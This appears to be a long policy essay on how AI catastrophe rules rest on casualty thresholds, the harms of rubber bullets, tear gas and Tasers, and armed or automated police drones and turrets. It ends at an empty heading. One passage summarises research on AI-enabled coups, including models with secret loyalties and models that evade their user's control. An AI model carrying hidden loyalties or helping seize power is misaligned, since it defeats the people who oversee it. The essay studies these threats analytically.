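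Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers throughout to "severe harm" without defining it or setting a numerical threshold, and adds a lower tier for harm that is "significant but not severe". Outside reviewers had to write their own definition for DeepMind's safety case, and this framework would not have given them one either. The company could treat mass detention as severe harm under the framework, but if it decided not to, outsiders would have no agreed standard for showing that it was wrong.

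Two of the companies name a harm that people can survive. Google DeepMind has an exploratory "critical capability level", a point at which a model needs extra safeguards, for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. The company has started to measure such manipulation. One experiment compared explicit steering, non-explicit steering and a baseline without AI, and recorded people's attitudes and behaviour (Google DeepMind, 2026). Researchers can evidently test for a harm without counting deaths, although a change of opinion in an experiment is very different from a stolen election.

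OpenAI's governance framework also lists harmful manipulation, including election interference. A year earlier, as Fortune (2025) reported, the company had said it would handle such risks through its terms of service and by monitoring users. The newer document keeps much of that approach. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but calls its work on manipulation exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it. OpenAI wrote the document partly to satisfy the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers manipulation, and this may help explain why the category returned.

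Neither company lists surveillance or detention as a separate category. A police force's use of a chatbot to identify dissidents would fall under these frameworks only if it also involved manipulation, hacking, weapons or a model out of control.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Companies also restrict how customers may use their models, and these limits don't depend on the number of victims. In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit, and Anthropic sued.

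Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He defended the limit on weapons mainly by arguing that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without people, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be needed for national defence. He objected to surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and Amodei warned that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

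The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons without human involvement. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. The objection is serious because voters, who can remove a government, have no say over Anthropic's usage policy, and a company could use the same power to block operations that most people support.

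The word "lawful" is central to both the contract dispute and SB 53, which excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Amodei complained that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, so a programme could be lawful and still dangerous. A limit on the kind of use covers such a programme from the first day, before anyone has been questioned or detained.

A company's contractual limit also has weaknesses that a statute doesn't. Anthropic's limit covered only domestic surveillance, so it didn't protect people abroad. A customer who dislikes a contract term can go to a competitor, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day or so of the department's break with Anthropic. Companies can also change their policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind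 and Meta had all once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

Limits based on the kind of use can also miss deaths. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons don't cover an attack that human commanders order, however many people it kills.

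### Catastrophes in which nobody has to die

Some of the writers most concerned with the worst outcomes define them by something other than deaths. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck for good in a terrible form. The population of such a dystopia could be large and healthy throughout, whether a small group enforced it or it resulted from pressures that nobody wanted or could stop.

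The economist Bryan Caplan had described one version in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Caplan argued that the Soviet and Maoist systems weakened mainly from within, as old leaders died and their successors lost faith, partly because freer countries were visibly richer. A world government would have no freer neighbours to be compared with. Better surveillance would make dissent harder to organise, and longer lives for rulers would delay succession. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand or more, a figure no data could confirm. His account of how such a regime would survive is easier to assess, and surveillance is central to it.

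*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses on how power could change hands. Seizing a state has so far required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this check. The danger grows if such systems are loyal to one leader, if someone has built secret loyalties into them, or if only a few people have access to the most powerful ones. The paper's proposed remedies include training models to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities. A coup of this sort could be bloodless, since people seldom resist when they have no chance of winning.

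SB 53 would cover only some uses of AI to overthrow a government. A leader who openly directs an army of obedient machines is supervising them, so the clause on unsupervised crimes would not apply. A model with a secret loyalty might count as evading its user's control. If it did, and the people it served took a billion dollars of public money in one incident, the law would classify the overthrow as a catastrophe because of the financial loss.

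These threat models show that a sensible definition of catastrophe need not require deaths. But they set another very high bar, because the harm must be permanent, worldwide or both. Even the mass detentions in Xinjiang, which many outside estimates put at a million people or more, would not on their own qualify as an unrecoverable dystopia in Ord's sense. Holding a thousand people in American cells for a month would fall far short. In Ord's or Caplan's argument, their detention matters mainly as an early sign that a government is acquiring the means of permanent control, but it deserves attention whether or not anything worse follows.

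### The case for casualty thresholds

One reason OpenAI gives for the high bar in its Preparedness Framework is that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their magnitude. The company adds that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. This is reasonable, because a team looking for signs that a model could help start a pandemic will do that job worse if it also has to judge every complaint about police software. But Google DeepMind's lower tier for "significant" harm shows that a framework can cover smaller harms without treating them all alike.

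A number is also clearer than a phrase such as "abusive surveillance", so a company has less room to argue about it. This helps most after an accident, when investigators can count the victims. But much of SB 53 applies beforehand, when a developer has to use considerable judgement to forecast whether a model could contribute to 51 casualties. The law is enforceable mostly because California's attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Most of these violations are easy to prove without estimating casualties.

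Another argument is that developers should be responsible only for what they control. They can train a model to refuse to help create a virus and test it before release, but they cannot test whether a sheriff will ignore a suspect's alibi. This argument is largely right for narrow software that flags a face and leaves the rest to an officer, and in those cases rules for the police will do more good than rules for the developer. The argument is less convincing when a general-purpose model searches the records and chooses the names itself. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department also shows that developers can restrict surveillance by contract, although those restrictions may not hold if a powerful customer objects.

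The defence of a narrow definition relies most heavily on other laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both state that they leave existing duties and remedies in place, and false arrest was unlawful long before either law. A narrow definition also limits which local rules SB 53 overrides. The act overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If catastrophic risk included wrongful detention, a city might lose the power to regulate developers whose models help to run its jail.

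But a lawsuit comes after the detention, and the detained person must first find out that software was involved. A lawsuit normally deals with one case, so the state learns little from it about how often the same model has made the same mistake. If the federal government acted lawfully, there may be no grounds to sue.

This is a particular problem because the law's stated purpose is to produce evidence. The defence of casualty thresholds justifies leaving wrongful detention out of the definition of catastrophic risk, but it is a much weaker reason to leave it out of incident reports, which SB 53 already requires for a single bodily injury in some cases and without any injury in others. California could require a report whenever a frontier model materially contributes to a wrongful detention, without changing the threshold of 50. Developers will often not know what happened to the person their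 model picked out, so the duty might work better if it also applied to the police and jails that use the model.

The law's built-in review is unlikely to produce this change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Newsom opened another route in September 2026 with an executive order that, Moses reports, called for recommendations by 16 November on expanded incident reporting.

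## Injuries from rubber bullets, tear gas and Tasers

Police forces buy rubber bullets, tear gas and Tasers because these weapons rarely kill, so a count of deaths records little of the harm they do. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that police encounters injure more than 70,000 people a year in the United States, roughly seventy times the number of fatal police shootings. That figure includes bruises, and it counts injuries from bare hands as well as weapons. Medical studies of less-lethal weapons are narrower in scope, but they describe who lost an eye, a limb or their life.

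### How the weapons injure

Doctors and engineers call rubber bullets and similar rounds kinetic impact projectiles. These include plastic batons, foam-tipped rounds, loose pellets and cloth bags of lead shot. They injure by transferring their kinetic energy to the body. A large, slow projectile usually leaves the skin intact but can break bones, rupture organs or cause bleeding in the brain. A small, fast one tends to go through the skin.

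The usual safety test for rubber bullets is based on their energy, but injury also depends on the size of the area they hit. *Kinetic Impact Projectiles* (2022), part of the Lethal in Disguise 2 report by Physicians for Human Rights and a network of civil liberties groups, traces most official guidelines to a 1977 US Army pilot study. After tests with rubber balls an inch wide, the Army put the threshold for severe damage at about 120 joules. A typical birdshot pellet leaves the gun with only about 8 joules, yet it can pierce an eye because all of its energy lands on a spot about 3 millimetres across.

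Manufacturers try to reduce the danger by telling police to keep their distance and aim low. These instructions conflict, because a projectile fired from farther away hits with less force but is harder to aim. Rounds that meet the manufacturer's specifications can still kill. In Bogotá in 2019, a police captain fired an unmodified bean bag round that matched the manufacturer's data sheet. It hit Dilan Cruz, an 18-year-old protester, in the back of the head and killed him.

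CS, the most common tear gas, is a powder that a canister heats and disperses as a cloud. It triggers pain receptors in the eyes, airways and skin, causing tears, coughing and spasms that force the eyelids shut. Pepper spray contains an oil from hot peppers that acts on a different receptor. Most people recover within an hour, but the dose matters. Lethal in Disguise 2's *Chemical Irritants* (2023) estimates that ten minutes in air with 140 milligrams of CS per cubic metre can be lethal. Outdoors, the centre of a canister's cloud can reach 2,000 to 5,000 milligrams per cubic metre. People usually survive because they can walk away and the wind thins the cloud, so the gas is far more dangerous in a closed room. The canister is also a heavy metal object, and some police fire it straight at people.

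A Taser shoots wired probes that attach to the body and deliver pulses of electricity. The pulses make the muscles contract, so the person loses control of their body and often falls, and some people hit their heads. A probe can also puncture a lung or an eye. Doctors still dispute how often the current disturbs the heart. Experiments on healthy volunteers have found little danger. But Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues (2025) point out in *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* that manufacturers funded several of these experiments, and that the people police shock may be ill or have taken drugs.

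### The 2017 reviews

Rohini Haar, an emergency physician and researcher in Berkeley, led two systematic reviews published in 2017. In a systematic review, researchers search the literature by rules they set in advance, which makes it harder to pick only the studies that suit them.

*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*, a review by Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, covers 26 articles from 1990 to June 2017. The articles describe 1,984 people, of whom 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Of the injuries that people survived, 71 percent were severe, meaning that they needed professional treatment.

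The outcome depended heavily on where the projectile hit. Strikes to the head and neck caused about half of the deaths and 83 percent of the permanent disabilities. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 ended in permanent blindness, while 7 of 738 injuries to arms and legs caused permanent disability (Haar et al., 2017). These figures support the advice to aim at the legs, if the weapon is accurate enough to hit them. In several of the studies, projectiles hit bystanders instead of the people police were aiming at.

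The second review, *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017), covered tear gas and pepper spray from 1990 to March 2015. Its 31 studies described 5,131 injured people, and about three quarters of their injuries were minor. Two people died. A man in Bahrain stopped breathing after someone fired CS gas into his home, and a person in Nepal died of a brain injury from a canister.

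The review's main count of permanent disabilities is 58, although one passage gives 67. Of the 58, 23 were breathing problems such as asthma, 14 were psychiatric symptoms and 3 were skin conditions. The other 18, nearly a third, were caused by the blunt impact of canisters rather than by the chemicals. They included four cases of blindness or a ruptured eye, three amputations and one case of persistent vegetative state.

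### How many disabilities a death count misses

*Lethal in Disguise 2* updated both reviews with newer studies. The number of permanent disabilities per death is a rough measure of the harm a death count leaves out.

| Weapon and period | People in the studies | Deaths | Permanent disabilities | Disabilities per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectiles, 1990–2017 (Haar and colleagues) | 1,984 | 53 | 300 | 5.7 |
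| Projectiles, 2016–2021 (Lethal in Disguise 2) | 2,190 | 12 | 945 | 79 |
| Irritants, 1990–2015 (Haar and colleagues) | 5,131 | 2 | 58 | 29 |
| Irritants, 2015–2022 (Lethal in Disguise 2) | 119,113 | 14 | 19 | 1.4 |

Disabilities outnumber deaths in every row, but the ratio ranges from 1.4 to 79, so these figures are not a reliable basis for estimating disabilities from a known number of deaths. Much of the variation comes from which patients doctors chose to write about.

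In the first row, 154 of the 300 disabilities came from a single study of eye patients, and 17 of the 53 deaths came from a single study of fatal cases. Without those two studies, the ratio of disabilities to deaths falls from 5.7 to about 4.

The ratio of 79 mostly reflects metal birdshot, a hunting ammunition that police in Indian-controlled Kashmir have fired at crowds for more than a decade. The first *Lethal in Disguise* report left these weapons out. In the update, Kashmir accounts for 1,669 of the 2,190 people and 1,323 of the 1,575 eye injuries. Eye surgeons can count the people who go blind but not those who die before reaching an eye clinic. *Lethal in Disguise 2* also cites an Indian press report that pellet guns killed 24 people and blinded 139 in Kashmir between 2010 and 2019. That is about six people blinded per death, well below the ratio of 79.

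The figures for irritants are even less reliable. The earlier review recorded only two deaths, so one more would have cut the ratio of disabilities to deaths from 29 to 19. Lethal in Disguise 2 puts the earlier study's totals at 13 deaths and 70 disabilities, a ratio of about 5. In the newer research, 104,940 of the 119,113 people come from three large databases that record little beyond deaths and broad categories of injury, so many permanent disabilities could be missing.

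Haar and colleagues' count also leaves out some deaths, because they excluded indirect injuries. They mention four stampedes after police used irritants, in Egypt, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Zimbabwe and South Africa, which killed at least 89 people in total. Adding those deaths would reverse the result, giving at least 91 deaths and 58 disabilities, though nobody counted how many people the stampedes disabled. The claim that a death count misses most of the serious harm is therefore much better supported for projectiles than for gas.

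The ratios also treat chronic asthma and an amputated leg as one disability each, a problem that disability weights are meant to solve.

### Eye injuries in Chile

The protests that began in Chile in October 2019 provide an unusually complete record because one public hospital in Santiago runs the national referral centre for eye injuries. Rodríguez, Peña and colleagues (2020) reviewed the hospital's paper files for 18 October to 30 November in *Ocular trauma by kinetic impact projectiles during civil unrest in Chile*. Projectiles were the suspected cause of 182 eye injuries in those six weeks. About half of the patients had severely impaired sight or were blind in the injured eye when doctors first examined them. Some may have recovered, but 13 did not, because surgeons had to remove the contents of the eye. Fifteen patients were under 18.

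All the projectiles came from cartridges of twelve 8-millimetre balls. The police had described the balls as rubber, but a chemical analysis found only 20 percent rubber, with silica, barium sulphate and lead among the other ingredients. Police rules required officers to fire from at least 30 metres. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that balls this hard could rupture an eye even at that range, though they had no measurements of the officers' distance. The head of the police restricted the weapon on 10 November and a ban followed on 19 November, but the hospital recorded nine more cases after the ban.

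The hospital treated about three quarters of the country's eye injuries in this period, so the national total was higher than its 182 cases. *Psychological Experiences of Ocular Trauma and Traumatic Dental Injury Victims*, from October 2025, cites 460 severe cases between October and December. *Visual-functional impact of people affected by severe ocular trauma during social protests*, by Varas, Campos and colleagues, examines how the loss of sight affected the daily lives of 85 people who entered a rehabilitation programme in Santiago over the following year.

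Rules that count injuries might also leave out these 182 patients. A threshold like California's would cover them only if six weeks of protests counted as one incident. All but one were injured in only one eye, so most would probably not count as blind under the CCW's ban on blinding lasers.

Projectiles that miss the eyes can still cause dangerous chest injuries. *Verification and optimization of impact-response consistency in human thoracic targets*, from September 2026, mentions dozens of reported chest injuries from police projectiles in Los Angeles in 2025. It also cites an older set of 373 projectile injuries in which the chest accounted for 19 percent, second only to the abdomen.

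### Why there is no risk per shot

These reviews don't show how dangerous it is to fire one rubber bullet, because they include only people who were already hurt, and nobody knows how many shots were fired. The 1,984 people in the first projectile review could have been injured in the course of ten thousand shots or ten million. Lethal in Disguise 2 found that police records of when and where officers used irritants are hard to obtain and often too poor to analyse.

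The available cases are not a fair sample. Doctors are more likely to publish dramatic injuries, which makes the weapons look worse, but some injured protesters avoid hospitals because they fear arrest, which makes the total look too small. According to NCJA's *Report counts injuries in thousands from crowd dispersing devices*, which summarises an Associated Press story, most of the data in the 2023 update came from emergency rooms, and Haar said that nobody could estimate the total number of deaths from the devices. Newer projectile studies contain many more eye injuries than older ones, but this may partly reflect greater interest among researchers.

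A few studies include the number of people exposed. In *Exposure to the Riot Control Agent CS and Potential Health Effects*, Dimitroglou, Rachiotis and Hadjichristodoulou (2015) found illness rates of 12 to 40 percent among exposed people. These rates give little information about permanent harm.

### Whether Tasers reduce injuries

The records for Tasers are better because many American police departments require a form whenever an officer uses force, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Nielsen and colleagues combined 19 studies covering 117,789 incidents. The studies were mostly American and based largely on such records. In those they rated as high quality, injuries followed about 27 percent of Taser uses, 6 percent of pepper spray uses, 31 percent of uses of physical force such as holds and punches, and 41 percent of baton uses. If these figures are taken at face value, using a Taser instead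 of a baton makes an injury less likely.

The best-known evidence for Tasers is a study of 24,380 incidents across American police agencies by MacDonald and colleagues (2009). According to Nielsen and colleagues' summary, people subjected to a Taser had about a third of the injury risk of people subjected to other kinds of force. The risk was slightly lower still with pepper spray. The study also found that the risk of injury was 30 to 53 percent lower after agencies adopted Tasers than before. If that effect is real and general, Tasers have prevented a great many serious injuries.

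However, MacDonald and colleagues did not count punctures from Taser probes as injuries, and Nielsen's team gave the study the lower of its two quality ratings. A higher-rated study of 13,913 cases found that Tasers were 1.65 times as likely as physical force to injure people, and three times as likely as pepper spray. Police officers also filled in most of the forms, and an officer may not notice an injury or want to report one.

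Counting only injuries from Tasers could be as misleading as counting only deaths, because Tasers may also contribute to deaths. One study in the same review found that sudden deaths in custody were 6.4 times as frequent after police adopted Tasers as before. Nielsen's team rated the study as low quality, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show that Tasers caused any of the deaths. *Lethal in Disguise 2*, by Physicians for Human Rights, describes electrical weapons as a contributing factor in more than 100 American deaths in custody.

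### Whether safer weapons replace guns or add to them

The strongest argument for less-lethal weapons is that officers will use them when they would otherwise have fired a gun. A bruise from a rubber bullet, or even a lost eye, is better than a fatal wound. Critics reply that officers who believe a weapon is safe will also use it when they would otherwise have talked, waited or done nothing.

Until March 2010, only sergeants and field training officers in Chicago could carry Tasers. The department then made them available to patrol officers. Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, studied this change using a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in a group affected by a policy with changes in an unaffected group. Taser use rose sharply, but at first Tasers replaced other kinds of force only to a limited extent. After the department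 retrained its officers, Tasers replaced more of both the harsher and the milder kinds of force.

Ba and Grogger found no evidence that officers fired their guns less often after Tasers were introduced, though fewer shootings were the policy's main promised benefit. Their follow-up paper, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019), reached the same conclusion. Police shootings are fairly rare, so a small reduction could be hard to detect in one city.

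The critics were only partly right about Chicago. Officers used Tasers far more, but the number of injured civilians and the injury rate per incident did not change, and fewer police officers got hurt. Injury counts leave out the pain of the shock itself, so more people may have suffered even though recorded injuries did not rise.

The Chicago result and the agency comparisons can both be true. A weapon with 35 percent of the usual injury risk will injure as many people if officers use it nearly three times as often as the force it replaced. Studies that compare injury rates per incident cannot detect this, because they leave out encounters in which police would otherwise have used no force.

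The evidence that a reputation for safety encourages use is weaker for projectiles. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* warns that underreporting the risks may contribute to "prolonged and increasingly liberal use". That is plausible, and Chile's police kept using balls they had described as rubber while doctors published daily warnings. But nobody has done a study like the Chicago one for rubber bullets, partly because few forces record how often they fire them.

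### What the record implies for automated weapons

People fired all of these weapons, so the studies contain no direct evidence about machines that choose when to fire or whom to hit. Some of the findings still apply, because a pellet to the eye or gas in a closed room is equally dangerous whether a person or a machine fired the weapon.

Automation could reduce some human errors. Officers misjudge distances in a moving crowd, and Lethal in Disguise 2 cites an experiment in which stress made shooters much less accurate with a less-lethal launcher. Stress would not affect a machine's aim, and the machine could measure distance and block shots at anyone too close. But the distance check would help only if the minimum distance were right, and Haar et al. found that safe distances are poorly validated and vary between manufacturers.

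Rounds that release several projectiles caused 96 percent of the eye injuries in the 2016–2021 studies. The pellets spread out in a cone after they leave the barrel, so better aim would do little to keep them from hitting someone's face or a bystander. For these weapons, the choice of ammunition matters more than whether a person or an autonomous system fires them.

Injury studies are least informative about the decision to shoot. In South Africa in 2018, police shot and killed Thembekile Fana, 61, with rubber rounds after he had stopped running and raised his arms, according to a witness. A machine might recognise a surrender more reliably than those officers did or miss it altogether, and injury studies cannot show which. Physicians for Human Rights worries that operating these weapons remotely, such as by drone, limits a person's ability to judge how much force a situation needs.

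Automation might also lead police to use force more often. If officers already use a Taser more freely than the weapons it replaced, they may use an automated launcher even more freely if using it puts no officer in danger. The Chicago study gives some reason to expect this but no way to estimate how large the effect would be.

An automated launcher could record the time, range and target of every shot, which would provide a count of shots fired that the medical reviews lack. Researchers could then calculate the risk of injury per shot, but only if police forces released the logs and somebody traced the people who were hit, including those who never went to a hospital.

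## Armed police drones and automated turrets

Drones, ground robots and fixed turrets can carry tear gas, rubber bullets or a Taser. In most armed machines that police have bought or considered, software does some of the flying, tracking or aiming, while a person decides when to fire. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), a legal survey, lists the use of force as one of four main functions of police robots.

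### From gas alarms to school drones

In 2015, the researcher Michael Crowley catalogued devices that deliver tear gas and similar irritants by remote control. According to The Intercept, companies were promoting drones that drop pepper spray, ground robots that fire large numbers of projectiles at protesters, and a system that floods a prison with gas when someone flips a switch. Crowley warned that police could use such devices to gas a large peaceful crowd, subjecting everyone in it to cruel or degrading treatment.

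A German company sold a machine that released tear gas automatically when its robbery alarm went off. It had the most autonomy of any device in the catalogue and may also have been the simplest, since gas spreads through a room without any tracking or aiming. Nobody had to approve the release, so the machine arguably counts as an autonomous weapon system. Because it released the gas indoors, a cashier would breathe it as well as the robber.

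Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a more complicated system in June 2022, about a week after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Its press release, which ADN America (2022) quotes, described a "non-lethal, remotely-operated TASER drone system", so a person would have controlled the drone. Other parts of the plan were more automated. *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone* describes a version from a book by Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, in which the drone launches by itself when a microphone with AI software detects gunfire. AI News reported that Axon also wanted people and AI to monitor a network of cameras to identify an attacker before the first shot. If the Taser failed to stop the attacker, the operator could ram the drone into them, according to Fortune (2022).

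A few weeks earlier, Axon's AI ethics board had voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot study of Taser drones. Nine of its twelve members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the project the same day. In their letter, *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), they objected to both the drone and the plan to surround possible targets with live-streaming cameras. They thought the surveillance would harm communities that police already watch too closely, and that the plan had no realistic chance of ending mass shootings. Smith had argued that the drone could save lives and that the public should discuss it (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022).

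The Israeli army went further than Axon and installed working machines. In November 2022, the Associated Press reported that robotic guns made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter stood over the al-Aroub refugee camp in the West Bank and in the city of Hebron. The guns could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software tracked people, but the company said a soldier always chose the target. Smart Shooter also sells rifle sights that use the same kind of tracking and aiming with live ammunition. They follow a target the soldier has marked and delay the shot until a hit is likely.

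The West Bank is occupied territory, so the law of armed conflict applies there alongside human rights law, and the CCW's exclusion of ordinary policing may not exclude these turrets. But the description that the Geneva group adopted in 2026 would probably still exclude them, because a soldier picks each target.

American schools are now trying a version of Axon's idea. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote in June 2026 that Campus Guardian Angel would run trials in Georgia and Florida that autumn. The company's drones are designed to swarm around a gunman, crash into him and shoot irritants at him. The company has said that its own pilots fly them remotely from Texas. EFF objects that the online demonstrations mostly show drones hitting motionless mannequins, and that a gunman who shoots at a small moving drone might hit people fleeing behind it. These are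 good reasons to want realistic tests, but they do not show that the drones would make an attack worse.

Police in New Orleans have no armed drones, but their published rules would briefly have allowed them in 2026. The New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2026), a manual with a revision date of 21 June, barred weapons on drones "without prior approval, in writing, from the Superintendent of Police". The 2024 version had banned such weapons outright. 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* (2026) reports that after a local activist group noticed the change, the department replaced the manual with one that bans all weapons and hazardous materials. The department said that the June text was a draft and that it would not arm its drones.

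The draft did not distinguish between a gun and pepper spray, set criteria for the superintendent's approval, or specify who would aim and fire. It forbade police to use "specialized weapons" from a drone against people at protests and special events, but let officers depart from its procedures in an emergency or with approval from the captain in charge.

The following table separates the tasks in each system.

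| System | Moving or flying | Finding and tracking people | Aiming | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German gas alarm, 2015 | Fixed in place | Alarm detects a possible robbery | None needed | Automatic |
| Prison gas system, 2015 | Fixed in place | Staff | None needed | Staff, with a switch |
| Axon drone, 2022 (halted) | Remote operator, with automatic launch in Smith's book | People and AI watch cameras | Remote operator | Remote operator |
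| West Bank turrets, 2022 | Fixed in place | Software tracks and a soldier selects | Software assists | Soldier gives the order |
| School drones, 2026 | Remote pilot | Remote pilot | Remote pilot | Remote pilot |
| New Orleans drones, 2026 | Partly automated, under a remote pilot | Remote pilot, with cameras | Unarmed | Unarmed |

### What more autonomy would change

Unarmed automated drones are spreading quickly. Under "drone as first responder" programmes, a drone leaves a docking station and reaches an emergency before officers do. By February 2026, more than 1,000 American public safety agencies, including police and fire departments, had the federal waivers that such programmes need, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* (Ludwig, 2026)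 describes the police drones as navigating with AI. A department that later wanted to arm a drone would already have the docks, pilots and permits.

Staffing is a large part of the appeal. Kasakove (2026) quotes the president of a New Orleans crime commission, who supports the drones because "you don't pay overtime to drones". At present each flight in New Orleans has a remote pilot with final authority over it, which limits how many drones the police can fly at once. More autonomy would let one officer supervise several machines, but with less time for each decision. If one officer supervised twenty launchers and each flagged a person twice a minute, the officer would formally remain in charge but have only 1.5 seconds to approve or reject each shot.

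Remote and autonomous weapons also remove the danger to the officer. International standards let police use firearms in self-defence or to defend others from an imminent threat of death or serious injury. When a man with a knife faces a machine and nobody else is nearby, the police may have no one to defend, so they can wait. In principle, they should therefore need less force than before.

Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at EFF, expects armed robots to make officers use force more often. He told 404 Media that officers already find it easy to use force on a person standing in front of them, and that pressing a button would be easier still. The Policing Project raises a similar concern that officers may use force more readily on a figure on a screen. Police have used too few armed robots for studies to settle the question, but the rise in Taser use in Chicago gives Guariglia's prediction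 some support.

These effects don't require autonomy, because a remote-controlled launcher also keeps the officer safe and puts the target on a screen. With full autonomy, software would also decide from sensor data whether a person's behaviour justified force. Police law makes that decision the hardest to automate.

### The tests for police force

Two UN documents set the main international standards for police use of force: the 1979 Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials and the 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms. Police may use force only when strictly necessary for a legitimate purpose, and it must be proportionate to that purpose and to the seriousness of the offence. They should try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life.

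The law on police use of force requires necessity and proportionality whether police use a gun, a baton or pepper spray. It therefore covers any injury that police inflict without good reason, including one that heals. The main weakness of death-based rules is that they leave out such non-lethal injuries.

Suppose a protester throws a bottle, then turns and walks away. A camera might correctly detect the throw, but an officer must also judge whether force is necessary and proportionate, and both answers can change within seconds. Necessity depends on whether the person is still a threat and whether a warning would be enough. To judge proportionality, the officer must weigh the thrown bottle against the chance that a rubber bullet will blind the thrower or a bystander.

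Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon would fail these tests because it could not reliably interpret intentions, tone of voice or context. Protests are especially difficult because people push each other without being violent, wear helmets or gas masks for protection, and carry mock weapons to make a point. Someone who hits an attacker in self-defence can look much like the attacker. A person who doesn't know how to surrender to a robot may also panic, and the software may treat the panic as a threat.

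Amnesty International also argues that officers must keep reassessing a situation so that they can stop or reduce force, which a machine with fixed instructions cannot do. But it says a machine that adapts to small changes in behaviour becomes unpredictable, and is therefore no longer under meaningful human control. Amnesty concludes that only a human can lawfully decide to use force, whether lethal or less lethal.

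The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because designers could let a machine adapt only by withholding force. For example, a launcher could need a person's approval to fire but cancel the shot by itself if a child stepped in the way. Its exact behaviour would be hard to predict, but the only surprises would be shots it didn't fire. The machine would still be under control, though it would not satisfy a critic who thinks software should never apply force to people.

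Amnesty's point about responsibility is harder to answer. Under the Basic Principles, senior officers are responsible if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were using unlawful force but did not do all they could to stop it. If nobody could have predicted what the software would do, everyone involved has an excuse. A government could remove that excuse by making the police force liable for every injury its machines cause, regardless of fault. This would help victims get compensation but would not identify anyone to discipline.

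Even human rights bodies sometimes limit their rules on autonomous weapons to lethal force. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that police at an assembly must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply "lethal force" without meaningful human intervention. Read literally, this doesn't cover a drone that can only spray tear gas. In 2016, two UN special rapporteurs, Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, said more broadly that officials must stay personally in control of the release of force, which covers the tear-gas drone too.

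### Whether a machine could be fairer than an officer

Defenders of autonomy can argue that these machines should be compared with real officers, who get frightened, angry and tired. Human Rights Watch concedes that a machine would not respond to a threat in fear or anger. It would also have no reason to punish anyone for an insult. It could apply the same threshold for using force to every person at a protest, and engineers could test its responses to thousands of recorded scenes before anyone armed it, which is more testing than any police academy can give a recruit.

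Human Rights Watch replies that a machine would also lack the human reluctance to hurt other people. Compassion can lead an officer to hold back when the rules would allow force. The organisation also sees little prospect of a machine that could calm a standoff by talking as well as a person could. That claim, from 2025, looks less certain now that AI systems hold fluent conversations, although talking fluently is different from persuading a terrified person who is facing an armed robot.

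Consistency is valuable only if the machine is right. An officer who mistakes a phone for a gun may shoot one person, but if a software update introduces the same mistake, every launcher that runs it may shoot people holding phones until somebody notices. Likewise, a biased model that rates people from one ethnic group or people with a disability as more threatening will do so everywhere it is used. But investigators can find and correct a fault in one program more easily than a habit spread across ten thousand officers, provided the police keep records and let outsiders see them.

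Nobody has compared an autonomous police weapon with officers in realistic conditions, so the claim that machines would use force more fairly is still a hypothesis. At protests, the case against letting these weapons fire is stronger than the case against letting them hold fire, because rubber bullets can blind people, and wrongly withholding one seldom leads to so serious an injury. The two cases are much closer in strength during a school shooting, when wrongly withholding a shot could lead to deaths.

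### Rules against deadly force and rules against any force

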